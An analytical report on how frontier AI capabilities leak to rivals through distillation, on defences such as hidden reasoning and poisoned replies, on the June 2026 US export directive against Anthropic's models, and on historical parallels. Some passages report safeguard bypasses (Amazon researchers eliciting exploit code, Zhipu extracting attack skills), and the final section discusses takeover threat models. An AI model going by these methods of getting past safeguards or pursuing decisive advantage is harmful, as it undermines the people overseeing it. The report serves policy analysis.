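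The evidence that large-scale collection took place is fairly strong. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to named researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that industry partners in some cases saw the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI separately reported activity linked to Moonshot. But outsiders can't check the account records, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it supports limits on chip exports to China. It argues that Chinese progress would look less impressive, and the limits more effective, if people knew how much of that progress came from American models.

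It is much harder to show what effect the copying had. A count of exchanges measures how much material a firm collected, but the firm may have trained on only part of it. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused firms could do with their own models.

The agencies' advisory is weaker evidence than its official source suggests. It lists the American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't be right as it stands. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could learn from without evading access controls.

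The best-known accusation also has gaps. In July Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official in the Trump administration, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. The advisory repeated the claim. Fable had gone on sale only on 9 June, and the government suspended it later that month. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, so it had a few weeks at most to use Fable's answers. That may be enough time to refine a model, but it is hardly enough to account for most of what the model can do. Anthropic's September report lists only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, which appears from unwire.hk's description to have been Zhipu's.

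### How far behind the followers are

Two research bodies measured in 2026 how many months open-weight models lag behind the best models. Epoch AI used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind scored no higher. On average, that date was four months earlier.

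"No better" needs a definition, because every score is uncertain. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This threshold favors the open-weight model. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

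The real gap may be even longer than six months. Models that a company never releases usually have no public scores, so the index leaves them out. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

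In July, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models only on cyber skills. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and in simulated attacks on whole networks. It then matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, equalled a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and one nearly seven months old on the simulated attacks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

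The summary overstates V4-Pro's abilities. On the main simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at cyber tasks even when it was new. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also warned that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large gains in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

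Neither study can separate copying from independent progress, because both compare only when models came out and how well they performed. A follower four months behind may have trained on the leader's answers, read the same published research, hired experienced staff or worked out the method itself. Some open-weight models come from American firms and some Chinese models are closed, so the studies also don't compare suspected copiers with everyone else.

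An older case shows how hard it is to tell why a rival caught up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which popularised models that reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open-weight model of this kind, followed four months later, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of one set of programming tests. Meta had needed more than a year to match GPT-4 with an open-weight model. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, so rivals knew it was worth paying for. But the American agencies say DeepSeek also distilled American models for R1, and either could explain the four-month lag.

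### Whether a withheld model leaks less

A holder that keeps its best model to itself removes the main source of this leakage, because outsiders can't train on answers they never see. The 2026 cases are consistent with this. The distillers Anthropic caught targeted its public models. Zhipu first tried to extract attack skills from Fable, then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards. This is weak evidence, though, because copiers can only use models they can reach.

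How well withholding protects a technology depends on what the holder withholds. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so every ordinary answer from Fable shows a copier some of what Mythos can do, and only the blocked answers stay out of reach. OpenAI's separately trained cyber models reveal less to the public, but their answers still spread beyond OpenAI's direct customers. Axios reported that OpenAI lets firms such as Accenture and IBM build these models into security products and services for their own customers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers in November, it said attempts to distill its models were increasing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*.

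Copiers can't learn directly from a model that only the holder's staff use. But if the holder uses it to train a public model, as developers often do with their larger models, a copier who distills the public model also picks up a little of the withheld model's capability.

Announcing a capability also helps rivals by showing them that it is possible. In April, Anthropic announced that a general-purpose model could find flaws that had survived for decades. A rival that knows this is less likely to waste money on an approach that fails, but it still has to find the method. A holder could keep the model's existence secret, but it would still be exposed to theft, departing staff and independent discovery, and outsiders would have no way of knowing what it held.

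### What slows leakage, and what it costs users

Protecting the weights inconveniences ordinary users the least, because encryption and tighter access controls mainly affect the company's staff. But these protections do nothing against distillation. Measures against distillation have to restrict what customers do or see, and most of the customers they restrict are honest.

Companies can start by restricting who gets an account. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters had posed as these most often. Genuine students and new firms now face stricter checks as a result. Anthropic's ban on sales in China also shuts out millions of people who have no plan to train a rival, and the resellers depend on these people for their income.

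Hiding the reasoning is a more precise defence. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated tools tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. However, users see only a summary of the reasoning, which makes it harder to find where an answer went wrong. The protection may also be modest, given how well OpenAI's student model learned without the exact reasoning.

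Automatic monitoring can catch copying that account checks miss. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for help with data analysis look suspicious even if each one looks innocent alone. But a company that tests its own software with Claude may also send thousands of similar requests, and a strict limit would block it along with the copiers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its cyber safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security. A chat user may be able to review the flagged action, but a flagged task sent through the API stops.

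The American agencies recommend a less visible method, subtly altering replies to suspected copiers so that they make worse training material. This could ruin a large collection of replies without alerting the copier. Anthropic is developing related safeguards and says it wants to avoid making the service worse for legitimate customers. But legitimate customers are sometimes wrongly suspected. A bank blocked by mistake can complain, but if it gets a slightly worse answer instead, it may put that answer into its software without noticing.

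## How sharing can deter rivals and make users dependent

Account checks, hidden reasoning and altered answers all make copying harder. A holder can also try to remove a rival's reason for building its own version by offering access on such good terms that a separate project isn't worth the cost. Phoenix and Treder hoped for something like this when they proposed putting restricted nanofactories in ordinary homes. Economists had studied the same idea for patents in the 1980s.

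The economist Nancy Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, considered a firm that has a market to itself and a possible rival deciding whether to invest in research. If the research succeeds, the rival enters the market with its own technology, which may be better than the incumbent's. Gallini argued that the incumbent can do better by licensing its technology to the rival before the research begins. The rival still enters the market, but it has little left to gain from inventing its own technology.

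### A licence that suits both sides

Suppose a holder earns 100 as long as nobody else has its technology. A rival could develop its own version at a cost of 25, and competition would then leave each company earning 40. The rival would keep 15 after paying for its research, so it has a reason to go ahead. The holder first offers it a licence that, after fees, leaves the rival with 16 instead of 15 and the holder with 70 instead of 40.

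| | Holder | Rival | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The rival builds its own version | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| The rival takes the licence | 70 | 16 | 86 |

Both companies do better with the licence than with a contest. Together they earn 31 more, of which 25 is research the rival no longer has to pay for and 6 comes from weaker competition. If the rival owes a fee on every unit it sells, it can't cut its prices as far, so customers probably pay for part of the companies' gain.

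Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, found that in a market with two firms, licensing encourages research when both start with similar costs, perhaps because each hopes to sell its invention to the other. It discourages research when one firm is well ahead. A holder with a large lead should therefore find it easier to deter rivals' research by licensing than one whose rivals are close behind.

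The example also depends on the rival's threat being real. If the research cost 45 instead of 25, the rival would lose money by entering, and the holder could refuse a licence and keep its 100. The example further assumes that both companies know roughly what the research would cost and bring in, and that there is only one rival. With three, the holder would have to satisfy each of them out of profits that shrink as more companies sell the same thing.

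This case also assumes only one holder. When several companies have similar technology, refusing a licence achieves little, because a potential rival can get one from another company. The company that refused then faces a new competitor and receives no fees. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are roughly in this position, which gives each a reason to sell access even to customers that might one day compete with it.

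Leakage makes the licence more expensive for the holder. If the rival could cut its research costs from 25 to 10 by training on the holder's answers, it would make 30 on its own. The licence would have to leave the rival with more than 30, so the holder could keep less than 56 of the joint 86. The licence also gives the rival those answers to train on.

### Why a state may build anyway

Gallini's model assumes that the holder will honour the licence. Suppose instead that the holder might withdraw it, leaving the rival with nothing. If the chance of withdrawal is one in sixteen, the licence is worth 15 to the rival on average, no more than building would be. If the chance is one in ten, the licence is worth 14.4 on average, so the rival builds.

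The holder can offset this risk with money. Raising the licence's value from 16 to 17 makes up for a one-in-ten risk, and the holder can easily afford the difference. But money may not be enough for a state, which could lose far more than its profits if the service stopped. If a sudden cut-off would do damage of 100, perhaps because power stations ran out of fuel, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of it lowers the licence's value from 16 to 14.84. A government that thinks its independence is at stake may refuse to take the risk for any payment.

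The holder could promise never to withdraw access, but the promise is hard to believe if the holder keeps the means to break it. This problem is worse with cloud access than with an ordinary patent licence. A manufacturer that licenses a patent usually learns how to make the product and keeps that knowledge if the two sides fall out, whereas a cloud customer has no copy of the technology to run once its access ends.

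A state can also buy the service for its current needs while funding a project to build its own. In that case, sharing may add to the holder's income without deterring anyone.

### Contracts and the cost of leaving

AI companies use prohibitions as well as good terms to keep customers from becoming rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all bar customers from using their services to develop competing models. In summer 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI replied that AI companies routinely test each other's systems.

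The ban leaves customers free to build a competing model without the holder's help. The ban was a minor restriction when chatbots mostly wrote text, but it is a larger one now that they write much of their users' software. A company whose engineers program with Claude would have to keep it out of any work on a competing model. The ban mainly restrains customers who keep their word. Anthropic says the Chinese developers it accused of distillation opened accounts under false names to get around such rules.

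The difficulty of switching suppliers holds customers more firmly. A business adapts its instructions to one model, tests its software against it, and may have a fine-tuned version that exists only on the holder's servers. Its programs also call the model without anyone typing a question, so the business may have to search its own software to find out how dependent it is. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to look for such calls in internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems, some of which adopt the newest model automatically.

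Switching costs strengthen the holder's bargaining position once the customer has signed. If leaving would cost the rival in the example 10, the value of its alternative falls from 15 to 5. At the next renewal, the holder can worsen the terms until the licence is worth only 6, and the rival will still stay. A rival that expects this will ask for a long contract, keep a second supplier, or build its own version before it becomes dependent. Switching costs may therefore deter the most careful customers, who are often the most capable.

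### Watching users and cutting them off

Dependence can be mutual, since a supplier needs its customers' money. Writing in *International Security*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) argued that in networks this dependence is often unequal. They observed that large networks tend to develop hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. A bank, for example, wants to join the messaging system that other banks already use. A state with authority over a hub can then use other countries' dependence against them, which Farrell and Newman called "weaponized interdependence".

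They described two ways of doing this. The *panopticon effect*, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell, lets a state learn what others are doing from the traffic through the hub. The *chokepoint effect* lets it cut them off from the hub. To use either, the state needs the hub on its territory, as well as laws and agencies that can force the hub's operator to obey.

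Farrell and Newman compared American control over two networks, financial messaging and the internet. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both collect information and exclude other countries, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could collect information without asking its allies, but it had no domestic institution that could demand the exclusion of another state. American economic and military strength was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

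Earlier scholars were less worried about interdependence. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye thought global networks would have several hubs, and that the gaps between them would fill in over time. Both views may be right over different periods, since a hub can give its controller power for years while the people it threatens build another.

AI services fit the theory only partly. An AI company can read its customers' requests and close their accounts, so both effects in the theory are available to it. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the condition in terms of any actor that exploits its position in a network, which would include a company. But a bank needs the same messaging system as other banks, whereas a customer of Claude gains little from other people using Claude and can switch suppliers with some difficulty. That makes an AI company a weaker hub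 than a financial network, unless its model can do something no other model can.

### Nuclear fuel

Uranium enrichment is one of the closest historical parallels, because the United States sold the product for decades while keeping the technology. After the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international ownership of atomic energy, American policy relied on secrecy. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different approach, Atoms for Peace. The United States then supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, training and fuel in return for inspections and promises of peaceful use.

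Most power reactors need uranium with a higher proportion of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium has. Enrichment plants raise that proportion, and they can also raise it far enough for a bomb. By selling enriched uranium and keeping the plants to itself, the United States let other countries use nuclear power without having the most dangerous part of the technology.

The offer discouraged at least one rival project. In the mid-1950s, several Western European governments studied building a joint enrichment plant. As Gallini's model would predict, most of them lost interest after the United States announced a price for enriched uranium that the plant could not have matched. France still wanted a plant because it sought nuclear weapons as well as electricity, and the United States would not sell it uranium for weapons. It built its own at Pierrelatte in the 1960s.

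India's nuclear test showed that a promise of peaceful use could guarantee little. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States had supplied the heavy water for it. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. It called the test a peaceful explosion and denied that it had broken its promise.

The United States reacted with a 1978 law that required countries without recognised nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear sites to inspection if they wanted American fuel, even if they already had a contract. India refused, so the United States stopped deliveries to the Indian power station at Tarapur, which it had agreed to fuel for thirty years. France took over in 1982. The cut-off made America look unreliable and did not get India to accept the inspections.

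European customers had another reason to worry. In the summer of 1974, a few weeks after India's nuclear test, the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new enrichment orders because it had already committed the capacity of its plants. Some customers could get only conditional contracts. For a country planning reactors, a supplier's lack of capacity is nearly as serious a problem as a deliberate refusal.

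Europe's main projects to enrich its own uranium began before the order book closed in 1974. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty behind their joint enrichment company, Urenco, in March 1970. France and several partners founded another, Eurodif, in 1973. These governments were uneasy about having one dominant supplier even before the cut-off. The events of 1974 must have made their case look stronger and helped the new plants find customers.

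Brazil is a better example of a country that acted after the shock. When the United States closed its order book, Brazil could no longer be sure of fuel for its planned reactors. In June 1975 it signed an agreement with West Germany that included enrichment technology. The American decision was probably not the only cause, since Brazil's military government had other reasons to want to master the technology. The German process never became commercially useful, and Brazil's navy later developed its own centrifuges.

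### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a test case for the same fear when the service is free. American military satellites broadcast precisely timed signals, and a receiver works out its position from their arrival times. The receiver sends nothing back, so the United States can't see who is using the system or bill them. GPS therefore has no panopticon effect, and in the 1990s it had only a crude chokepoint.

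The United States did use tiered access for GPS. For most of the 1990s it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, which could put a receiver off by about 100 metres. American and allied forces had an encrypted signal without the errors. Civilians soon found a way to correct them. A station whose exact location is known can measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a service of this kind for ships, so the government was paying to correct errors it had added itself.

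President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in early May 2000, which immediately made the civilian signal up to ten times more accurate. The European Commission had proposed a separate European system, Galileo, in February 1999. The better signal weakened the practical case for Galileo, and several governments hesitated over the cost. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to raise objections. European transport ministers still released €450 million for development in March 2002.

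Gallini's argument can't explain Europe's decision to build Galileo. GPS was free and worked well, so Galileo was unlikely to make money competing with it. The private consortium that was going to share the costs collapsed in 2007, and the European Union paid for the system with public money. European governments wanted a signal that the American military couldn't turn off, though they also had other motives, including contracts for their space industry.

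Ending the errors did not meet that concern, because the United States could still deny the signal in a particular region. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would lack the feature that produced the errors. Removing the feature was more convincing than promising not to use it, but the announcement came years after Europe had committed to Galileo. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, almost eighteen years after it was proposed, and Europe depended mainly on GPS in the meantime.

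### The American interventions of June 2026

A government owned the technology in the nuclear and GPS cases, but private companies owned the models that the United States restricted in June 2026. Until then, those companies had seemed to decide for themselves who could use their models.

Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued. The release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April added to the tension. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had in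 effect announced "a cyber weapon called Mythos", though he granted that the warning had some truth in it.

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly because technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified.

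Participating developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before they released such a model to other trusted partners, and would work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly did not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so the companies formally kept the final decision.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on Tuesday 9 June. It received an export control directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. It cited national security but gave no specific details.

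The Commerce Department's order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, which limited the harm to customers. National Law Review called the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The executive order's limits did not protect Anthropic, because the department used a different legal power.

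The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud partner. They had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

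This result clearly suited Anthropic, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other publicly available models. If he is right, the directive did not hinder attackers, who could have used a Chinese model beyond the Commerce Department's reach. The best case for the directive is that officials could reverse it. They had a worrying report about a three-day-old model, and pausing access while they checked did less lasting damage than wrongly leaving the model available might have done. But that would justify a pause of a few days more easily than one of nearly three weeks.

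Anthropic said it favoured giving the government the power to stop a release, under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It complained that this directive met none of those conditions.

On Friday 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 partners individually. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it could return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

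Oddly, Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was back in use while Fable 5 was still unavailable. This may be because the government could check a short list of organisations but not millions of customers. The government was also in no hurry to widen access to Mythos. The approval covered only American organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over its other partners at home and abroad.

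CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

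The framework that might have supplied a process was still unfinished. OpenAI was formally complying with a request, but the request was hard to refuse because the government had switched off a competitor's best models two weeks earlier. Altman had discussed the release with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, two days before the announcement.

The US Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A July opinion column in Business Standard described Mythos 5 as still restricted. Access to it was still limited, though by Anthropic's account the export controls had ended. Anthropic had offered Mythos only to vetted users from the start, but it was now deciding with the government who those users would be.

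Anthropic made concessions to get its models back. It trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests, so the concessions inconvenienced ordinary users too. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and computing power for official tests. Some of these promises extended work it was already doing. Neither side announced that any of this was a legal condition of the models' return, but Anthropic made the promises in the post announcing the return.

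### Who controls the switch

Farrell and Newman found that Washington had no institution that could demand the exclusion of other countries from the internet. The events of June showed that the Commerce Department could use its export powers to demand such exclusion from AI models. The department could not pick out foreign users precisely, but it could get the holder to cut them off within hours.

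Anthropic's terms allow it to cut off customers who violate its policies and to suspend a service that the law forbids it to provide. Customers can avoid the first kind of cutoff by following the policies, but doing so could not have protected them from the directive. Anthropic was technically able to switch its models off because it held the weights, and the government decided when Anthropic had to do so.

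Foreign customers therefore have to consider that either the company or its government could cut them off. In the earlier example, a rival preferred the licence as long as the chance of losing it was below one in sixteen, or 6.25%. Suppose the company and its government are each 5% likely to end access, independently of each other. The rival would accept either risk alone, but the chance that at least one of them ends access is 9.75%, so it builds its own technology. The company can offer better terms to make up for its own unreliability, but it can't promise much on behalf of its government.

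The nineteen-day suspension of Fable 5 probably mattered abroad mainly as a warning. A foreign bank or ministry now knows that its access can end on a Friday evening for reasons it will not learn, a risk it would not face with a downloaded model. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) relayed the complaint that the suspension had given valuable time to Chinese open-source developers, but nobody could build a competing model in nineteen days, and that is little time in a race with a gap of several months.

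China's commerce ministry had also recently met large technology companies to discuss whether to restrict exports of the best Chinese models, according to the Business Standard column, which relied on other outlets' reports. Chinese legal scholars had proposed a law that would let the state keep such models inside the country or withhold them from the public altogether. The scholars had met months before the American directive, so the directive can't have started this discussion. It may still have strengthened the case for restrictions, much as the closed order book strengthened the case for Europe's enrichment plants.

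If China limited exports of its models, other countries would have fewer ways to avoid dependence. Users could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but those would fall behind as new ones appeared. Governments could pay for their own developers instead, as Europe paid for Galileo. That might be quicker than it was with satellites, since open-weight AI models trail the best by months. But it would still require a developer that can keep up, and according to the column, Europe's leading candidate, the French company Mistral, had lost a lot of ground.

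## Whether the lead shrinks or grows

Whether Mistral or any other follower can keep up depends on how fast it progresses by itself and how much it learns from the leader. A leader that shares access can affect both, and it earns money it can spend on extending its lead. A simple model, invented for this report as an illustration, shows how these effects combine. Its numbers are not estimates for any real company.

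### A simple model of the lead

Suppose we measure capability in doublings, so that a leader one doubling ahead is twice as capable on whatever test we choose. The leader gains *g* doublings a year. The follower gains *h* doublings a year from its own research, plus *k* times the gap between the two from leakage. Leakage grows with the gap because a follower that is further behind has more to copy.

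While the gap is small, there is little to copy and the leader pulls away. As the gap widens, copying speeds up the follower until both gain *g* doublings a year. The gap then settles at

gap = (*g* − *h*) ÷ *k*

From then on, the follower needs gap ÷ *g* years to reach the leader's current level, which is the time lag. The capability ratio is 2 to the power of the gap.

In a hypothetical case, a leader that shares nothing gains 3 doublings a year. Its follower gains 2, and *k* is 1.5 because some ideas escape through departing staff and published research. When the leader starts selling access, the income pays for more computing power, which raises *g* to 3.5. The follower comes to rely on the leader's service and cuts its own research, so *h* falls to 1.5. But the follower can also train on the answers it buys, which raises *k*.

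| | *g* | *h* | *k* | Gap in doublings | Capability ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 2.7 months |
| Sharing, moderate leakage | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.4 months |
| Sharing, heavy leakage | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 months |

Sharing increases the lead if leakage is moderate, but if leakage is heavy, the leader stays further ahead by sharing nothing. Sharing increases the capability ratio if *k* is below 3, but it lengthens the time lag only if *k* is below about 2.6. If *k* is 2.8, sharing puts the leader further ahead in capability, yet the follower reaches the leader's present level sooner.

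The two measures move apart even more if the leader's research speeds up. Suppose *g* rises slowly while the follower's own pace stays at 1.5 and *k* stays at 2:

| Leader's pace (*g*) | Gap in doublings | Capability ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.4 months |
| 7 | 2.75 | 6.7 | 4.7 months |
| 14 | 6.25 | 76 | 5.4 months |

The capability ratio keeps growing, but the time lag never exceeds 1/*k* years, which is six months here. A follower that far behind trails by *g*/*k* doublings. Each year, copying alone adds *k* times that gap, or *g* doublings, which matches the leader's pace. So a follower could stay less than six months behind and still face a leader dozens of times as capable.

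The model wrongly treats capability as a single number, though Kimi K3 came much closer to the American models on general tests than on attacking software. It also assumes that a follower can always use what it copies, but a company without enough chips may be unable to train or run a much larger model. It includes only one follower, and it assumes that all of the leader's capabilities leak at the same rate, which is wrong if the leader withholds its best model.

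The paces *g* and *h* also don't depend on how capable the two sides already are. That assumption would be a serious mistake if AI does much of the work of building better AI, or if each further improvement matters less than the one before.

### The case for shrinking

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued that each further improvement matters less, and that cheap models will therefore approach the best ones. They compared a leader whose spending on each model grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" follower that never spends more than $1,000.

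Their measure of performance is *loss*, which tells how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They used a published formula that relates loss to *C*, the amount of computation that goes into training:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation can bring the loss below 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Returns diminish steeply because the exponent, 0.155, is small. Ten times as much computation removes only about 30% of the loss above 1.7.

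Both sides benefit from better chips and better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year and that better algorithms make that computation go 2.8 times as far. The follower's $1,000 therefore becomes about 3.9 times as effective every year. The leader gets the same improvement and spends more as well, so its effective computation grows 14-fold. If both start with the same effective computation *C*₀, the difference in loss after *t* years is

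1070 × [(3.9^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155) − (14^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155)]

The difference in loss between the leader's and the follower's models starts at zero, peaks after about 3.3 years, and then shrinks. After ten years, the leader spends over 300,000 times as much on a model as the follower, but the difference in loss is less than half its peak. With an older formula that has a smaller exponent, the peak comes after about ten years.

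Under the same formulas, however, the follower's time lag keeps growing. After ten years, the follower has only as much effective computation as the leader had after a little over five, which puts it nearly five years behind. The two models converge only in how well they predict text, because those years make less and less difference to prediction.

Small differences in prediction can still matter for long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, they look almost equal on a single question, but on a task with fifty independent steps the first succeeds about 60% of the time and the second about 8%. Gundlach and colleagues converted loss into scores on a standard knowledge test and similarly found that the leader's advantage lasted longer when a task required more correct answers in a row.

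They expected faster convergence for people who only want to use a model. The price of a given level of performance had been falling at least ninefold a year, so someone on a small budget could soon afford to run a model as good as the best. Consistent with this, 2025 price data showed that the best models costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best at any price. But many of those cheap models run on their developers' servers, so the developers can still withdraw them.

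The data on training were inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues had no figures for computation, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap between small models and the best ones looked constant or growing.

More recent rankings are mixed too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. A model 25 points ahead would win only about 54% of the votes. But the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%. All four companies have enormous budgets, so the small gaps between their models are little evidence of what a follower with $1,000 could do.

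Gundlach and colleagues said their argument applies to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They were unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or for models that train on data they generate themselves, because those methods change what a model learns as well as how well it learns. They also said it may fail in direct competition, where a runner who is 1% faster wins nearly every race and an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender missed.

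Even if others eventually catch up, the leader is far ahead for a period first. Gundlach and colleagues called this period a "governance window", because trusted organisations could use it to learn how to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They also warned that small groups could use it to accumulate power.

### Gradual progress and decisive advantage

Many people who expected AI to improve gradually thought this would prevent a decisive strategic advantage. They expected the technology to spread among many rivals through trade and theft, as industrial technology had, and thought the others could combine against the leader. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still thought there was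 at least a 30% chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did before. At a hundred times the speed, a lead of less than four months would be enough. The comparison is loose, since a modern army sent back thirty years would soon run short of fuel and spare parts, but a fixed lead does seem to be worth more when progress is faster.

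He then explained how one project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. All projects can use published ideas, but only the project that keeps a discovery secret can use it. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to work with. If having more ideas helps it find new ones, its advantage grows.

Kokotajlo doubted that leaks would speed up as much as research, because spies would still have to work their way into organisations. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also doubted that the leader would have to sell its discoveries, since DeepMind had survived for years on its parent company's money. He imagined the leading AI companies going quiet early on and relying on funding from investors or governments.

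In this scenario, leaks and sales narrow the leader's advantage from a year to six months. Kokotajlo equated six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but this is an arithmetic error. If progress is ten to a hundred times as fast, six months is worth 5 to 50 years. It would reach his thirty-year threshold only if progress were at least sixty times as fast.

Critics attacked the claim that a project could keep its lead, but Kokotajlo found the most important mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, a rival that would have needed three years to rediscover the leader's secrets needs less than four months.

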